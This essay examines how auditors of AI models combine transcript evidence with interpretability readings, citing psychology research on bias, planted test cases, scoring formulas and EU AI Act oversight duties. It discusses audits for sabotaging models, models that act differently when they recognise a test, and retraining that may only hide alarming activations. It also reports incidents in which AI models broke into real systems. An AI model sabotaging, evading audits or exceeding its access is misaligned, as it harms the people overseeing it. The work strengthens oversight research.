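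In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra says that an evaluator who publishes only a high-level judgment gives outsiders little basis for telling a good investigation from a poor or overly friendly one. If the evidence were available, scientists could form their own views, and companies could learn in detail what their competitors do. Cotra accepts that publication will be incomplete. When METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it published a methods appendix but not the prompts or code.

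Published evidence still wouldn't be enough to calculate how much weight reviewers give internal and output findings, because there are only a few such reviews a year and a lens-model study needs dozens of cases. Researchers could create the cases by writing short fictional risk reports, varying the internal and output findings independently, and could then ask experienced reviewers to rate the risk in each. The financial audit managers who assessed a fictional insurer did a similar task. Reviewers might behave differently with a real model and months of work, so the results would be most useful for finding large differences in weight.

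### Recording a first verdict

A simple remedy is to have auditors write down a probability based on one kind of evidence before they see the other. Researchers can use this to measure how much the second kind of evidence influences auditors, and it also keeps that evidence from affecting their first judgment.

Experts need that protection. In 2006, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers said the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Three examiners changed their verdict to no match, one said there was not enough information, and only one repeated the original verdict. Forensic scientists have since proposed that examiners analyse and document the print from the crime scene before seeing a suspect's print or other facts about the case. An auditor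 who has read that a model is "planning to deceive the user" may likewise find deception in a transcript that would otherwise seem harmless.

But writing down a verdict can make people defend it. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. If auditors react similarly, a rule meant to preserve the value of internal readings could make them neglect those readings.

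The order in which auditors see the transcripts and the internal readings should therefore depend on which error a company fears more. Recording a verdict from the transcripts first guards against a persuasive but false reading. If auditors tend to ignore the readings, it may be better for some of them to start with the readings. A company could assign the order at random for its first few dozen audits and compare the results. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no is untested on auditors, but it might also help, since an auditor can move from 20% to 45% without admitting to a mistake.

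### Making people deliberate

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested what they call cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while preserving the flavour. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose for themselves before seeing the recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

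Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate overreliance on wrong recommendations, compared with ordinary displays of a recommendation and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organization that chose its audit software based on auditors' preferences might reject the version that helped them.

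The veterinary radiologists' results suggest that a procedure can lower overreliance just by making people more stubborn. Its designers therefore have to count both the errors it prevents and the good evidence it causes people to reject.

A question aimed at a particular mistake may work better than a delay. Before using a reading, an auditor could be required to answer, "What would this model do differently if the reading were false?" This targets the common error of assuming that an idea represented in a model influenced its behaviour. An auditor who can name a difference can then test for it. Answering takes a minute or two, but over hundreds of readings that would use up much of an audit, and people soon learn to fill in compulsory boxes without thinking. It therefore makes sense to ask the question only about readings that would change a verdict.

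### Separate reviewers

A company could also give the transcripts to one reviewer and the internal readings to another. Neither could interpret one kind of evidence to fit the other, and the reviewer assessing the internal readings couldn't fall back on outputs. Someone else could then combine their separate ratings.

In the earlier worked example, suppose that two reviewers each produce ratings that correlate at 0.8 with their own cue, and that their errors are unrelated. Combining the two ratings with the best weights would give a correlation with the truth of about 0.54, twice the original auditor's 0.27. A single auditor who used the right weights but was as inconsistent as the original would reach 0.47, so much of the gain comes from fixing the weights.

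If the two reviewers meet and talk first, they may overlook the internal evidence. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" experiments, in which each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can find the best answer only by pooling them. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that such groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. The hidden-profile groups also spent far more of their discussion on facts everyone already knew than on facts only some members had. In an audit, everyone may have read some transcripts, while only one person has studied the activations. The group could easily talk mostly about the transcripts, so each reviewer should submit a written rating before any discussion.

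Separation works poorly when the evidence makes sense only in combination. "This feels like a constructed scenario" has a different meaning when the model is refusing to commit blackmail in an obvious test than when it is responding to a real customer's request. The reviewer of the internal evidence therefore needs to know at least what the model was doing. A third person who sees everything at the end could look for such combinations, but this requires paying another reviewer, who may also favor outputs, the preference that separation was meant to avoid.

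### Known cases among the real ones

An organization can measure how often its auditors miss hidden aims by secretly giving them some models whose hidden aims it knows. It can also include harmless models with alarming but false interpretability readings to measure how often auditors overreact.

Airport security staff work under a system like this. Scanners project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags, and the staff learn at once whether they noticed them. The images measure performance and also make weapons seem less rare, which could matter because people tend to miss things more often when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A person who audits honest models month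 after month is also looking for something rare.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study that tested whether pre-deployment audits can catch models trained to openly sabotage the company. According to the study's title, they can. This supports trusting the audits against overt saboteurs, but those are the easy case. A company would also need to test its audits on saboteurs that behave well in nearly every transcript.

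Real incidents can serve as known cases too. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a fourth incident, which was in a set of transcripts where models had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents and no others as serious.

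Finding four out of four is encouraging but weak evidence. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The incidents also came from tests built by the same evaluation partner, so a scan that finds these four may do worse on incidents elsewhere. Getting a better estimate would take more cases of more kinds. Even if auditors found 18 of 20 planted aims, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

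Planted models are expensive to make, and auditors may learn to recognize them by traces of the special training. If one audit in ten is a test, a team that spends two weeks on each model also loses four weeks in every 20 audits. A cheaper test would use prepared dossiers, which an auditor could read in an afternoon. These would test how auditors weigh evidence, but not whether they know how to look for it.

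### Rules for following up a reading

Auditors who are free to decide how to respond to an alarming reading can easily dismiss it because the tools sometimes produce false readings, the deadline is close, or the transcripts look fine. An organization can make this less likely by writing down in advance which readings require further inquiry. For example, it might require an investigation whenever readings mention concealment in at least three unrelated conversations, whatever the auditor thinks of the transcripts.

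The rule would only trigger an investigation, so a false reading would waste time but wouldn't be enough to judge a harmless model unsafe. This suits current activation readers, whose best successes came when researchers confirmed their readings by another method.

The cost depends on how rare hidden aims are. Take the invented tool from the training example, which raises an alarm for 90% of models with a hidden aim and 30% of harmless ones, and suppose that 50 models in 1,000 have such an aim:

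| Rule | Hidden aims investigated | Harmless models investigated | Share of inquiries that find an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 45 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 14% |
| Two alarms | about 41 of 50 | about 86 of 950 | 32% |

The second row assumes that the alarms are independent. Two readings from the same tool usually aren't, because the same source of error can affect both. Agreement between tools that work differently is more informative, but only if they don't share a weakness. Two activation readers that both describe the surrounding text do share one, so their agreement would not count as independent evidence.

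Anthropic's large transcript scan used this kind of rule on outputs. The first stage searched for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for closer review. A fixed first stage makes a search of that size possible, but it would miss any incident without the listed signs. A list of suspicious phrases in internal readings would have the same limitation. Auditors should be free to investigate beyond the rule, and checking a random sample of cases that did not trigger it would help estimate what it misses.

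Fixed rules also affect how developers behave. If a company retrains a model until the interpretability tool stops raising alarms, the training may have removed the bad aim or only changed the activations that triggered the alarms. After such retraining, the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that the model has no bad aim.

### Replacing the judge with a formula

An organization could go further and use a formula to combine the evidence. Psychologists found decades ago that a linear model fitted to a judge's decisions often predicts the truth better than the judge does. They call this judgmental bootstrapping. The result is strange because the model is built entirely from the judge's own decisions.

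The lens model equation explains it. A formula that applies the judge's weights without variation has perfect consistency (R_s = 1), so the term with C disappears and achievement is G·R_e, or matching times predictability. The formula gains what the judge loses through inconsistency and gives up whatever valid information the judge used outside the weighted sum. It wins when

G·R_e·(1 − R_s) > C·√((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

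With the average values from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 review, a judge would need a C above about 0.35 to beat the formula, far more than judges typically have. The models of the judges had an average achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

Kaufmann and Wittmann reached a similar conclusion in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016), another meta-analysis of lens-model studies. The models did better than the judges, and their advantage was larger when judgments were checked against an objective fact than against a test score or someone's opinion. The researchers found no clear evidence that the advantage depended on the field or on whether the judges were experts. Correcting for flaws such as measurement error made the models look better still.

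For AI oversight, bootstrapping has the attraction that it doesn't require knowing the truth. A company could fit the formula to its auditors' past verdicts even if nobody ever learned which models had hidden aims. But a formula made in this way also preserves the auditors' mistakes, such as the neglect of the more informative readings in the worked example:

| Who or what decides | Achievement |
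|---|---|
| The auditor | 0.27 |
| A linear model of the auditor | 0.38 |
| Equal weights for both cues | 0.64 |
| The best weights | 0.67 |

If auditors fall back on outputs, a model of their judgments will do so with perfect consistency. Giving the output and the internal reading equal weight works much better here, and it doesn't require estimating the auditor's policy or the exact validity of either cue. It does require knowing that both cues are valid and which direction each one points in. With equal weights, an uninformative reading would only add noise, and a reading that signals honesty in some models would make the verdicts on those models worse.

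Mechanical combination, which uses a formula to combine cues, depends on those cues being validated. The lens-model studies mostly used cues such as test scores and symptoms, which the judges or researchers already partly understood. People are still learning when activation readings are accurate and whether they add anything to the transcript. A person or model must also turn a page of text into a number before the formula can use it, and this step may bring back the inconsistency that the formula was supposed to remove.

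A formula also needs stable conditions. One fitted to one generation of models can fail on the next because training has changed what the readings mean or how much the reasoning traces reveal. A human auditor might notice the problem, but the formula would keep producing scores.

Formulas can also miss a rare but decisive fact. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema, which should be overruled by anyone who knows the professor has just broken a leg. In an audit, such a fact might be a reading that indicates the model tampered with a specific file, followed by the discovery that the file has changed. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find exceptions too often. An organization could allow overrides only for reasons that someone else can check, and track how often the overrides turn out to be right.

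Until the cues are better understood, a formula is probably most useful as a check on the auditor's judgment. If it gives a high risk score to a model that the auditor has cleared, someone should review the model again. This provides some of the benefit of consistency but requires a second review whenever the formula and the auditor disagree.

### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, detect problems, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

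As originally adopted, the Act would have applied these duties from August 2, 2026 to systems for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, respectively.

The students who were only warned before running the simulated life-support system showed that awareness alone is a weak remedy. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the provision focuses on the company that makes the system, although automation bias also depends on where and how people use it. They question whether the law should require awareness instead of regulating the risk directly, and propose that technical standards take account of current research on how people work with AI. For example, a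 standard could require companies to report how often overseers catch planted errors, so that adding a paragraph to a manual would not be enough to comply.

Article 14 also names only one bias, over-reliance on a system's output. Overseers may instead ignore a good warning, such as an alarming internal reading, because the system's ordinary output looks fine. The duty to detect problems covers this failure in principle, but a procedure that only encourages distrust of automated advice could make it worse, since the warning is automated advice too.

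The article covers people who oversee a system in use, not reviews like METR's. A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, but it does not specify how much weight to give evidence from the models' internals.

#### Do overseers need explanations?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". People disagree about whether overseers therefore need explanations of how the system reached each answer. The text does not require one for every output. Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the system's role in it, but that right is meant to help them understand or contest the decision, not to help overseers catch errors.

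The case for requiring explanations is that a person can't exercise judgment about a score alone. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable knowledge of it and the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. An explanation could provide some of that knowledge. For example, someone who learns that a loan model rejected an applicant because of a mistyped income can correct the mistake, which the score alone would not have revealed.

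Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take the opposite side in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods can describe in general how a system works but can't reliably justify its decision about an individual patient, and they prefer thorough testing on many patients. The results from the clinicians with biased diagnostic models support their concern, since highlighted X-rays did not protect most of them from wrong advice. But a system that does well on average in testing can still fail an individual patient, and if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

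The two positions conflict less if the law specifies what an explanation must let the overseer do. Explanations that people can check against a passage or a document have helped them find errors, while explanations they had to take on trust often made them more confident. Either kind would satisfy a rule that only demanded explanations. A regulator could ask for evidence that overseers with internal readings reach more accurate verdicts than overseers without them, on cases where the truth is known.

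Ben Green proposed something similar for governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After surveying 41 policies, he concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight that such policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable. He would therefore require agencies to show that the planned form of oversight works before they use an algorithm, and to publish the evidence for public review. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. It would also slow adoption, and for frontier models the requirement would be hard to meet because auditors and realistic test cases are scarce. A developer could start with the 20 or 40 models it already keeps for testing its tools, provided it reports how uncertain the results are.
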